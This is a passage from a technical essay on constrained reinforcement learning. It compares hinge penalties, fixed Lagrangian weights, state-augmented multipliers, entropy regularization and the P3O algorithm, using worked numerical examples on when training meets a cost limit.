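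When no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ has at least two maximizers. Any constrained optimum maximizes it, and so does some deterministic policy, because the Lagrangian is an ordinary reward objective. Every point on the line segment between the two policies' occupancy measures is also a maximizer, so infinitely many policies tie.

Paternain and colleagues remark that weights and cost limits trace the same Pareto front, the set of reward-cost pairs where neither can improve without worsening the other. This is true of the front as a set of values, but a weight by itself can single out only the front's corners. Suppose again that the running example has a third action with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3. The risky action then maximizes the penalized reward for weights below 0.57, the new action for weights from 0.57 to 2, and the safe action for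 weights above 2. A designer who tries every weight obtains policies with costs of 1, 0.3 and 0. That is enough if the limit is 0.3, where the best policy is deterministic, but not if the limit is 0.2 or 0.5, where the best policy randomizes between two actions.

A fixed weight does most harm when a few decisions account for much of the cost, or when many decisions earn the same reward per unit of cost. Suppose the running example arises in 100 equally likely contexts, where the risky action always costs 1 but earns 0.01 in the first context, 0.02 in the second, and so on up to 1. With a limit of 0.305 on expected cost, the best policy takes the risk in the 30 most rewarding contexts, and half the time in the next one. A weight of 0.705 takes the risk in only those 30 contexts and loses just 0.0035 of the optimal reward of 0.26. But if the risky action earns 1 in every context, all 100 decisions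 change at the same weight, and the expected cost again jumps from 1 to 0.

The hinge avoids the tie because its objective bends at the limit, so its only peak can lie between two deterministic policies.

### A monitoring task with no usable weights

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues argue that some constrained tasks cannot be solved by any weighting of rewards, and that such tasks are common. In their example, an agent patrols three locations. From the base $R_0$, it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of these it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each location.

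A weighted sum gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can, so it spends half its time there and too little at the other two locations. If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent moves to $R_1$ and stays there. The same happens at $R_2$ if $\lambda_2$ is the larger. If both weights equal 1, every location gives the same reward and every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that finding a good policy among these is as hard as the original problem.

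Any stationary policy that starts from the base and spends a third of its time in each location must randomize in all three, one more than the classical count allows for two constraints. The count does not apply here because a deterministic policy that stays at $R_1$ and at $R_2$ never leaves whichever it enters first, so it has two separate sets of recurring states.

They infer that such tasks are common from the argument above. Unconstrained problems always have deterministic solutions and constrained ones often do not, so ties must be widespread. This convincingly shows that ties are common, but not how much reward or safety the agent loses because of them. The example with 100 contexts suggests the loss can be very small. The argument also applies only to weighted sums. If the agent instead loses $\kappa$ times its shortfall at $R_1$ and at $R_2$, any $\kappa$ above 1 makes spending a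 third of the time in each location the only optimal allocation. An extra step at $R_1$ means one fewer step at the base, but reduces the penalty by $\kappa$ as long as the agent is short of its requirement.

### Making the multiplier an input to the policy

Their remedy is to give the policy the current multiplier as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples states and multipliers together and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the weighted reward for each multiplier. During deployment, the multiplier changes after every $T_0$ steps. It rises in proportion to any shortfall against the requirement and falls if the agent has exceeded it, but never goes below zero.

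In the running example, the trained policy would take the risk when $\lambda$ is below 1 and avoid it when $\lambda$ is above 1. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes by $0.1 \times (\text{cost} - 0.3)$ after each episode. A risky episode then adds 0.07 and a safe one subtracts 0.03. The agent takes the risk 15 times in a row, which brings $\lambda$ to 1.05. After that, it takes the risk in three of every ten episodes. Since $\lambda$ never exceeds 1.07, the total cost above 0.3 per episode never exceeds 10.7, and the average cost over 1,000 episodes is at most 0.311.

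The agent does this without randomizing in any episode. The multiplier records past violations of the cost limit, and acting on that record can replace randomization. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves a similar result for a single limit, where a round-robin schedule of fixed actions is optimal.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased estimates, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier and $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. In their simulation of the monitoring task, the policy at $R_1$ switched between always staying and always leaving. No single policy met the requirements, but the time average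 at $R_1$ was one third. In a larger version, the agent moved continuously in a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

This guarantee differs from that of a constrained optimal policy. A policy with $p = 0.3$ has an expected cost of 0.3 in every episode, including the first, while each of the augmented agent's first 15 episodes has a cost of 1. The augmented agent meets the limit only over a long deployment, and the system must measure costs throughout. This may be acceptable for a limit on total emissions over a year, but less so if each episode affects a different person.

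### Averaging the policies from primal-dual training

Primal-dual training takes a gradient step on the policy for the current multiplier, then raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. In the running example, the policy drifts toward $p = 1$ while $\lambda$ is below 1, the excess cost pushes $\lambda$ above 1, and the policy drifts back toward $p = 0$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw the same cycle in the monitoring task. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000 because it had to relearn its behavior. If such a run is stopped at any given moment, the resulting policy may be far from optimal.

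The policies nevertheless have nearly the correct expected cost and reward on average over the run, so an agent that draws one of the saved policies at random for each episode does too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this average is over policies, not network parameters, and that finding a single set of parameters for the average policy is a difficult problem in itself.

Averaging a policy's parameters can give a very different result from averaging its probabilities, even when the policy has only one parameter. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and suppose training spends 30% of its time at $\theta = 5$, where $p$ is 0.993, and 70% at $\theta = -5$, where $p$ is 0.007. The average probability is 0.303, which is almost right, but the average parameter is $-2$, which gives $p = 0.12$. With $\theta$ at 10 and $-10$ instead, the average parameter would give $p = 0.02$.

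Averaging the action probabilities in each state can also fail, as the two-step example showed. If 10% of the saved policies always enter the room and take the risk and 90% do neither, drawing one policy per episode gives a cost of 0.1, but averaging their probabilities gives 0.01. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that it is tempting but erroneous to treat the long-run behaviour of a mixed policy as the mixture of long-run behaviours. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues claim that actions drawn from the average policy have the same long-run averages as the switching sequence. This holds if the agent draws a policy and follows it for a long time, but not in general if it draws a new one at each step. A correct single policy would weight each saved policy's probabilities in a state by how often that policy visits the state, and these frequencies are hard to estimate in a large problem.

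They also object that storing the whole sequence of parameters is impractical. With one cost limit, storing two networks is enough in principle. Each saved policy is a point in the plane of cost and reward, and the average lies inside the polygon that these points span. The point on the polygon's upper edge at the same cost earns at least as much reward and is a mixture of at most two saved policies. The difficulty is finding the right two from noisy estimates of cost and reward, and setting the odds between them.

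Another option is to change the relative speeds of the policy and multiplier updates. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a problem with one state, two actions and a limit of one half. When the multiplier moved slowly and the policy quickly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. With the speeds reversed, the policy converged to the optimum, but slowly and with oscillations, even without noise. According to the post, nearly all CMDP learning papers with two speeds use the arrangement that failed. If the multiplier could respond instantly, but only within the range from 0 to $\kappa$, it would equal $\kappa$ when $J_c$ is above the limit $d$ and 0 when it is below, so the Lagrangian term would equal the hinge penalty $\kappa\max(0, J_c - d)$.

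### Entropy regularization

Many training methods add a bonus for randomness, and this removes the tie. With the entropy $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ and a temperature $\tau$, the objective becomes $p(1-\lambda) + \tau H(p)$. Its slope is $1 - \lambda - \tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at

$$p = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\tau}\right).$$

With this term, every weight has exactly one best policy, and $\lambda = 1 + 0.847\tau$ gives $p = 0.3$. The claim that no fixed reward penalty recovers a randomized optimum therefore holds only without such a term. A KL penalty, common in language model fine-tuning, curves the objective in the same way.

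But the weight has to be accurate, and the required accuracy depends on the temperature.

| Temperature τ | Weight that gives p = 0.3 | p if the weight is 0.05 too low | p if the weight is 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.847 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 1.085 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.98 | 0.003 |

At $\tau = 0.1$, an error of 0.05 in the weight moves $p$ by about 0.1, which can put the expected cost a third over the limit. The hinge-penalized objective with the same entropy bonus peaks at $p = 0.3$ for every $\kappa$ above 1.085.

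Regularization also helps when training adjusts the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) compares a standard primal-dual method with a regularized one and an "optimistic" one, which corrects each step using a prediction of the next gradient. In its experiment, the standard method kept oscillating and its final policy violated the constraint. The regularized method oscillated at first and then approached a nearly optimal policy, while the optimistic method did not oscillate. The optimistic result shows that entropy is not the only way to end training on a randomized policy. A multiplier that keeps adjusting to the cost can move the policy to the right one among those that tie, which a multiplier fixed at $\lambda^*$ from the start cannot do.

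A single cost limit requires randomizing in at most one state, but the entropy bonus makes the policy randomize in every state. In a state where two actions have the same cost and one earns 0.2 more reward, a policy trained at temperature $\tau = 0.1$ picks the worse action about 12% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 nearly eliminates these mistakes, but then an error of 0.05 in the penalty weight moves the probability in the running example from 0.3 to almost 0 or almost 1.

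## Why a penalty on expected total cost is not a per-step reward

In general, no per-step reward has an expected total equal to the hinge objective $J_r - \kappa\max(0, J_c - d)$ for every policy, because whether the hinge penalizes a costly action depends on the expected cost of the whole policy. Training on the hinge switches between two rewards, $r$ when the expected cost is below the limit $d$ and $r - \kappa c$ when it is above. Near the limit, the penalty is active just often enough that its average weight is $\lambda^*$.

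### The gradient on each side of the limit

The hinge objective has a different gradient on each side of the limit:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[J_r - \kappa\max(0, J_c - d)\big] = \begin{cases} \nabla J_r & \text{if } J_c < d, \\ \nabla J_r - \kappa\nabla J_c & \text{if } J_c > d. \end{cases}$$

When $J_c < d$, the gradient of the penalized objective is $\nabla J_r$, the same as in ordinary training on $r$. When $J_c > d$, it is $\nabla J_r - \kappa\nabla J_c$, the same as in ordinary training on $r - \kappa c$. At $J_c = d$ the gradient is undefined, and every vector $\nabla J_r - \lambda\nabla J_c$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and $\kappa$ counts as a subgradient.

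Suppose the running example arises in two equally likely contexts, A and B, and the policy takes the risk half the time in A. If it never takes the risk in B, its expected cost is 0.25, and taking the risk more often in A raises the objective. If it takes the risk in B one time in five, its expected cost is 0.35, and with $\kappa = 2$ taking the risk more often in A lowers the objective, even though nothing about A has changed.

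A fixed per-step reward cannot behave like this, because its expected total is linear in the occupancy measure. In the original running example with $\kappa = 2$, the hinge objective is 0 at $p = 0$, 0.3 at $p = 0.3$ and $-0.4$ at $p = 1$. A per-step reward that matches the objective at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ gives 0 for the safe action and $-0.4$ for the risky one, so its expected total at $p = 0.3$ is $-0.12$ instead of 0.3.

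For nearly all such objectives, no per-step reward ranks the policies correctly, even if its scores are allowed to differ. This follows from a theorem in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) about rules that rank policies by several expected rewards. If a single reward on the same states and actions gives the same ranking as such a rule, then some fixed weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The hinge ranks policies within the limit by $J_r$ and policies over it by $J_r - \kappa J_c$, and one weighted sum can match both only in special cases. In the running example, this happens when $\kappa$ is below 1. The objective then rises all the way to $p = 1$, and $r$ alone gives the same ranking, but such a weight is too small to enforce the limit. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the constraint itself, with exceptions such as a limit that every policy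 meets.

The reward has to match the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so it must also compare imperfect policies correctly. If only the best policy mattered, a per-step reward would be enough whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For example, the third action from earlier has reward 0.6 and cost 0.3, and a reward penalty of weight 1 makes it the unique best choice at a limit of 0.3. But that penalty scores always taking the risk and always playing safe equally, although always taking the risk has an expected cost of 1. A hinge with $\kappa = 10$ scores them at $-6$ and 0.

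The hinge objective also has no Bellman equation. In a Bellman equation, the value of a state is the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, so an algorithm can choose the best action in each state without considering the rest of the policy. Suppose two contexts are equally likely, and the risky action earns 1 in context A but only 0.5 in context B, at a cost of 1 in both. Solving each context separately with a limit of 0.3 leads the policy to take the risky action 30% of the time in each, for an average reward of 0.225. The best joint policy takes it 60% of the time in A and never in B, and earns 0.3. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) states more generally that Bellman's equation and dynamic programming fail when the objective is nonlinear in the occupancy measure. $J_r$ and $J_c$ are each linear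 in it, so each still has its own Bellman equation.

### Switching at the limit

In the running example, let training update $p$ directly with step size $\eta$. Each step raises $p$ by $\eta$ when the expected cost is within the limit and lowers it by $\eta(\kappa - 1)$ when it is over. So $p$ climbs to 0.3 and then oscillates around it. For the rises and falls to cancel, the share $f$ of steps with an active penalty must satisfy $(1 - f)\eta = f\eta(\kappa - 1)$, so $f = 1/\kappa$.

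The same reasoning applies to other problems when the step size is small. If the policy stays near a point on the limit, its average update must be close to zero, so $\nabla J_r - f\kappa\nabla J_c \approx 0$. At a constrained optimum on the limit, $\nabla J_r = \lambda^*\nabla J_c$. Hence

$$f = \frac{\lambda^*}{\kappa},$$

and the average weight on cost, $f\kappa$, is $\lambda^*$. With $\kappa = 2$, the penalty is active half the time, and with $\kappa = 10$ a tenth of the time. A weight below $\lambda^*$ would need to be active more than 100% of the time, so it cannot hold the policy at the limit.

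The size of the swing depends on both $\eta$ and $\kappa$. The table gives the cycle that training settles into when it starts at $p = \eta/2$.

| Weight κ | Step size | Lowest p | Highest p | Share of steps with penalty | Average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.295 | 0.305 | 1/2 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.215 | 0.305 | 1/10 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.2915 | 0.3005 | 1/10 | 0.296 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.305 | 1/30 | 0.160 |

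The policy overshoots the limit by at most one unpenalized step, $\eta$, but it can fall below the limit by almost $\eta(\kappa - 1)$. Its average cost is therefore about $d - \eta(\kappa - 2)/2$. With $\kappa = 30$ and a step size of 0.01, the average policy uses only about half the allowed cost. This is one source of the overly conservative policies that Belouadah and colleagues report. The exactness theorem doesn't capture this effect because it concerns only the maximum of the objective, while the width of the cycle depends on how steeply the objective falls beyond that maximum.

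The problem can be worse with a nonlinear parameter. Let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, with a step size of 1 on $\theta$ and $\kappa = 30$. One penalized step from just above $p = 0.3$ lowers $\theta$ by about 6.1, which takes $p$ to about 0.001. The gradient there is so small that unpenalized training needs roughly 1,000 steps to return to the limit. The penalty is then active about once in 1,000 steps rather than once in 30. The formula $\lambda^*/\kappa$ no longer holds because it requires steps small enough that the gradients barely change within a cycle.

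The average reward over a cycle is $r - \lambda^* c$, and with a fixed weight this penalty cannot single out a randomized optimum. The switching succeeds because the weight responds to the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob will play each move a third of the time, all her strategies do equally well, but if Bob adapts, he can exploit any strategy except the uniform one. In the running example, a policy with $p = 0.3$ scores $p - \lambda(p - 0.3) = 0.3$ for every $\lambda$. Any other policy scores less when an opponent picks the least favorable $\lambda$ between 0 and $\kappa$. Training against this opponent is the same as training on the hinge.

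The post uses Danskin's theorem to justify taking a gradient step with the opponent's choice held fixed. The theorem applies when the opponent has a single best choice that varies smoothly with the policy. As the post notes, its Lagrangian doesn't meet these conditions, since the best multiplier can be infinite. Capping the multiplier at $\kappa$ removes the infinity, but at $J_c = d$ every $\lambda$ from 0 to $\kappa$ is equally good for the opponent, which is why the hinge has a kink there. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) also uses a game, for a broader class of problems. It shows that problems with objectives convex in the occupancy measure, including CMDPs, can't be formulated with a stationary reward, and recasts them as a game between a policy player and a cost player.

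### A reward that depends on the current policy

Although no fixed reward reproduces the hinge objective, a reward that changes with the policy does reproduce its gradient. Let $\rho$ be the occupancy measure, and rescale $J_r$ and $J_c$ by $1 - \gamma$, so that both are averages over $\rho$. The objective becomes

$$F(\rho) = \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) - \kappa\max\Big(0, \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a) - d\Big).$$

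Its derivative with respect to $\rho(s,a)$ measures how much the objective changes if the agent spends slightly more time on that state-action pair. This derivative is the pseudo-reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } J_c < d, \\ r(s,a) - \kappa c(s,a) & \text{if } J_c > d. \end{cases}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $F$ with respect to the network's weights is the ordinary policy gradient for $\tilde r$, with $\tilde r$ held fixed at its current value. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (2021) uses this construction under the name "shadow reward" for objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy measure.

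The pseudo-reward is valid only near the current policy. At $p = 0.4$ with $\kappa = 2$, it gives $-1$ to the risky action and 0 to the safe one. A small update correctly lowers $p$ toward 0.3, but training on the same pseudo-reward to convergence would drive $p$ to 0. So the algorithm has to recompute the pseudo-reward after every small update.

Under the quadratic penalty, the pseudo-reward is $r - 2\kappa\max(0, J_c - d)\,c$, so the weight on cost grows in proportion to the excess over the limit. With $\kappa = 10$, the risky action has pseudo-reward $-1$ at $p = 0.4$ and 0 at $p = 0.35$, where the policy settles. The weight there equals $\lambda^* = 1$, but only because the policy stays over the limit. Under the hinge penalty, the weight switches on and off and equals $\lambda^*$ only on average.

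### The policy gradient penalty method

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (April 2026), Wolf, Fatkhullin and He build an algorithm on pseudo-rewards. Their agent has no external reward and tries to maximize the entropy of its occupancy measure, which means spreading its time as evenly as possible over states and actions. It does this subject to a constraint, such as a cost limit or a maximum distance from a reference policy. The main algorithm penalizes violations quadratically, but they note in an appendix that a hinge penalty is easier to analyse when the objective and constraints are not smooth.

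Each iteration has four steps, shown below for the running example. The objective is the entropy of $(p, 1-p)$, the limit is 0.3, the penalty weight is 10 and the current policy has $p = 0.4$.

1. **Sample a batch.** The algorithm runs the current policy for a number of episodes and records the states and actions. Suppose that 4 of 10 episodes take the risk.
2. **Estimate the occupancy measure.** It counts visits to each state-action pair, weights a visit at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and averages over the batch. Here the estimate is 0.4 for the risky action and 0.6 for the safe one. With continuous states, where exact repeats are rare, the algorithm fits a model of the occupancy by maximum likelihood.
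3. **Compute the pseudo-rewards.** The entropy contributes $-\log\rho(s,a) - 1$, which is larger for rarer pairs: $-0.08$ for the risky action and $-0.49$ for the safe one. The estimated excess cost is 0.1, so the penalty contributes $-2 \times 10 \times 0.1 = -2$ to the risky action and nothing to the safe one.
4. **Take one policy-gradient step.** The algorithm treats the totals, $-2.08$ and $-0.49$, as ordinary rewards on the same ten episodes. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $-0.38$, so a step size of 0.1 lowers $p$ from 0.40 to 0.39. The algorithm then discards the pseudo-rewards and samples a new batch.

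Repeating these steps takes the policy to about $p = 0.334$, slightly over the limit because the penalty is quadratic. A hinge penalty would change only the third step, where it would contribute $-\kappa c$ whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

For an ordinary cost limit, the penalty depends on only one number from the occupancy estimate, the average cost. The full estimate matters for the entropy objective and for constraints such as a distance from another policy's occupancy measure. Earlier stochastic penalty methods often used extra samples or running averages to estimate the constraint's value and gradient separately. The new method estimates both from a single batch. This biases the gradient estimate, and the paper bounds the bias in its proof that the last policy converges.

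### Separate critics for reward and cost

The method sums the pseudo-rewards recorded after each action instead of training a critic, a second network that estimates the expected future reward from each state. These sums are noisy over long episodes, so most practical algorithms train a critic and use it to estimate advantages. A critic learns over many updates, so its estimates lag behind when the reward keeps changing.

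*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) trains a single critic on a changing reward. After every action, its algorithm updates a running estimate of the occupancy measure, derives a new reward from it, and adjusts the critic's action values toward that reward. This is reasonable if the reward changes slowly, but a hinge penalty makes the reward jump. In the running example with $\kappa = 10$, the value of the risky action alternates between 1 and $-9$. A critic that learns slowly averages the two, and if the penalty is active a tenth of the time, the average is 0, the same as the value of the safe action. The policy then gets no signal toward either action until the critic catches up. In a longer problem, if a state has an expected future cost of 2 and $\kappa$ is 30, its correct value falls by 60 as soon as the policy crosses the limit.

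Separate critics avoid this because $r$ and $c$ do not change when the policy crosses the limit. Each critic only has to track gradual changes in the policy, and the algorithm combines their estimates using the current weight. With several cost limits, some may be active while others are not, so each needs its own critic.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this design in an algorithm called P3O. P3O updates the policy several times on each batch, and then fits each critic to the totals that followed each state. Leaving out the clipping that keeps updates small, the penalty on a candidate policy $\pi'$ is

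$$\kappa\max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A_c(s,a)\Big] + (1-\gamma)\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big),$$

where $A_c$ is an action's cost advantage and the expectation is over the states and actions of the current policy $\pi$. The first term predicts how much the update will change the cost, and the second says how far the current policy is from the limit. Both are necessary, since advantages only compare actions with each other and don't show whether the policy as a whole exceeds the limit.

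Suppose the current policy in the running example has $p = 0.28$. The cost advantage is then 0.72 for the risky action and $-0.28$ for the safe one. For a candidate with risk probability $p'$, the first term is $p' - 0.28$ and the second is $-0.02$, so their sum is $p' - 0.3$. The penalty therefore switches on during the update once the candidate exceeds the limit, even though the current policy is within it. In longer problems the prediction is only approximate, because it assumes the new policy visits the same states as the old one. Zhang and colleagues apply the maximum to an average over the batch, and errors in that average can wrongly turn the penalty on or off.

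### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Constrained problems are a natural test of it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable behaviors, a ranking of behaviors, or a ranking of trajectories. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and for each definition they find tasks that no such reward can capture.

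In one of their counterexamples, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states, so the right action in one state depends on the policy's choice in the other. The hinge makes contexts A and B depend on each other in the same way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that enlarging the state resolves this counterexample. For a cost limit, however, remembering the current episode isn't enough, because A and B occur in different episodes.

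Bowling and colleagues find that a Markov reward can express preferences only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory and one further axiom about time. They show with a small example that constrained problems can violate two of the four, independence and continuity.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in equal proportion, with a third. In the running example, taking the risk 30% of the time is better than always taking it, which breaks the limit. Now suppose the agent has to play safe in 70% of episodes and can use its chosen policy only in the rest. The first policy then takes the risk in 9% of all episodes. The second takes it in 30%, which meets the limit exactly and earns more than three times as much reward, so the preference reverses. The hinge objective with $\kappa = 2$ also reverses.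 Before mixing, the first policy scores 0.3 and the second scores $-0.4$. After mixing, they score 0.09 and 0.3.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals. But the reversal is reasonable for anyone who wants to limit an average, because each safe episode leaves room for a risky one. Independence makes more sense for a designer who thinks each unit of cost is equally bad regardless of the total. That designer can use $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed $\lambda$ and needs no constraint.

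Continuity requires that if one option is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Under a strict limit, always playing safe ranks below a 30% risk and above always taking the risk. Any mixture of the 30% risk and always taking the risk that includes some of the latter breaks the limit, so none is exactly as good as playing safe. The hinge satisfies continuity because its objective changes gradually as the mixture changes. With $\kappa = 2$, a mixture with an overall risk of 60% scores 0, the same as playing safe. Replacing the constraint with a hinge therefore fixes the violation of continuity but not the violation of independence.

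When a single reward is not enough, an obvious alternative is a vector of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that such a vector can characterize any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, but this result does not cover a randomized optimum such as $p = 0.3$. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers should be open to describing goals in ways other than a scalar reward.

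In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári finds the hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. He still recommends working on single-reward methods first, because their gradient algorithms also work on constrained problems when another process adjusts the constraint weights. His impossibility result, like that of Skalse and Abate, applies only when the single-reward problem has the same states and actions as the constrained one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state, so neither result covers their method.

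## When gradient training stops at the wrong solution

Even when a hinge penalty is exact, training on it can end at a policy that breaks the limit. Global exactness, the sense used so far, concerns the best solutions of the constrained and penalized problems. Local exactness means only that the constrained optimum scores better than nearby points on the penalized objective. Neither guarantees that training reaches that optimum, because gradient training follows the slope from wherever it starts. Training can also reach the optimum at a penalty weight for which global exactness fails.

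### The cosine problem with a hinge

The cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, with a limit of 0.5 on $\sin x$, has its solution at $x = \pi/6$, or about 0.524. Replacing their weighted sum with a hinge gives the objective

$$\cos x + \kappa\max(0, \sin x - 0.5).$$

Just above $\pi/6$, raising $x$ lowers $\cos x$ at a rate of 0.5 and raises $\sin x$ at a rate of 0.866. The solution is therefore a local minimum for any weight above the local threshold, $0.5/0.866 = 0.577$, which equals the Lagrange multiplier. The global threshold is 1.732, because the penalty must also outweigh the drop in $\cos x$ at $x = \pi/2$.

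The point $\pi/2$ is a local minimum for every finite weight $\kappa$, even though $\sin x$ exceeds the limit by 0.5 there. As $x$ approaches $\pi/2$, the slope of $\sin x$ shrinks to zero, so the hinge contributes almost no gradient, while $\cos x$ falls at its fastest rate. If $\kappa$ is above 0.577, the objective has a ridge between the solution at $\pi/6$ and this local minimum, at $x = \arctan\kappa$, where $\sin x = \kappa\cos x$. Small gradient steps from below the ridge lead to $\pi/6$, and steps from above it lead to $\pi/2$.

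| Weight κ | Global minimum | Position of the ridge | Share of starting points that end at π/2 | Height of the ridge above the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | π/2 | none | 100% | none |
| 1 | π/2 | 0.785 | 50% | 0.414 |
| 2 | π/6 | 1.107 | 30% | 0.236 |
| 10 | π/6 | 1.471 | 6% | 0.050 |
| 100 | π/6 | 1.561 | 0.6% | 0.005 |

Training that starts within the limit finds the solution at $\kappa = 1$, even though the penalty is only locally exact at that weight. Training that starts at $x = 1.2$ ends at the wrong minimum even at $\kappa = 2$, where the penalty is globally exact. A larger weight shrinks the region that leads to the wrong minimum but does not remove it. At $\kappa = 10$ the penalized objective is 5.0 at the wrong minimum and 0.866 at the solution, yet training with exact gradients never leaves the wrong minimum. Noisy gradients might, because the ridge is only 0.05 higher.

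Adjusting the multiplier during training does not guarantee that training reaches the right solution. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain gradient updates of $x$ and the multiplier either oscillate around the solution or stop at an endpoint. With damped multiplier updates, training converged to the solution at every limit they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. However, all of these runs started at $x = 0.5$, and a hinge of weight 2 would also reach the solution from there. At exactly $x = \pi/2$, no multiplier helps because the slope it multiplies is zero.

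### The exactness theorem behind P3O

P3O, the algorithm that trains separate critics for reward and cost, comes with an exactness theorem for neural policies. Zhang and colleagues state that the constrained problem for one update and its hinge version have the same optimal solutions if $\kappa$ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. For a single limit, let $f(\theta)$ be the loss (the negative of the reward term), $g(\theta)$ the excess cost, $\bar\theta$ the constrained optimum and $\bar\lambda$ its multiplier. The proof rests on the chain

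$$f(\theta) + \kappa\max(0, g(\theta)) \;\ge\; f(\theta) + \bar\lambda\max(0, g(\theta)) \;\ge\; f(\theta) + \bar\lambda g(\theta) \;\ge\; f(\bar\theta) + \bar\lambda g(\bar\theta) \;=\; f(\bar\theta).$$

Milosevic and colleagues use nearly the same chain of inequalities for convex problems. Only the third inequality can fail for a network, because it requires $\bar\theta$ to minimize the Lagrangian over all network weights.

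Zhang and colleagues assume only that $\bar\theta$ is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. Such a point meets the limit, the gradient of the Lagrangian there is zero, and the multiplier is nonnegative and equals zero if the limit is slack. But the gradient is also zero at maxima and saddle points. In the cosine problem with a multiplier of 0.577, the Lagrangian is 0.711 at $x = 0$, 0.866 at the solution and 0.289 at $x = \pi/2$. The solution is a KKT point, but it maximizes the Lagrangian instead of minimizing it. If the KKT conditions were enough for the theorem, every penalty weight from 0.577 upward would be exact, but the true threshold is 1.732.

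The third inequality is justified if the Lagrangian is convex in the quantities that training adjusts. Over all policies, it is also justified under the Slater condition, because Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is then zero. Their result applies here because Zhang and colleagues write their constrained problem in terms of the new policy's own state distribution, which makes its constraint equivalent to $J_c \le d$. Neither justification applies to network weights. In the earlier example with four risk levels, the multiplier was 1 and the exactness threshold was 11.

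In practice, P3O keeps the visited states fixed when it makes predictions, so the third inequality holds if the update can choose the action probabilities freely. It doesn't hold in general when the update can only change network weights. Keeping the states fixed also introduces an error, which Zhang and colleagues bound by a multiple of $\kappa\sqrt{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the old and new policies.

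A weaker version of the theorem holds for networks. Suppose there is one cost limit, the functions are smooth, and the gradient of the cost is not zero at the optimum. Near the optimum, a policy can then gain at most about $\bar\lambda$ in reward per unit of excess cost, so any weight above $\bar\lambda$ makes the optimum a local optimum of the hinge objective. The multiplier is therefore the threshold for local exactness, but for a network it may not be the threshold for global exactness.

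The theorem also allows $\kappa = \bar\lambda$, where policies over the limit can tie with the optimum, as in the running example at $\kappa = 1$. The proof needs $\kappa > \bar\lambda$ to rule out these ties.

Zhang and colleagues cite as an advantage of P3O that it can start from any policy, including one over the cost limit, without a separate recovery procedure. Barrier methods lack this advantage because their penalty is undefined over the limit. P3O's hinge penalty is defined there, but that does not guarantee that training will reach a safe policy.

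### Policies that cannot improve in small steps

In the cosine problem, the wrong solution where training can get stuck is at the edge of the allowed range. A policy can also get stuck where its probabilities are 0 or 1, when reducing its cost requires two changes at once.

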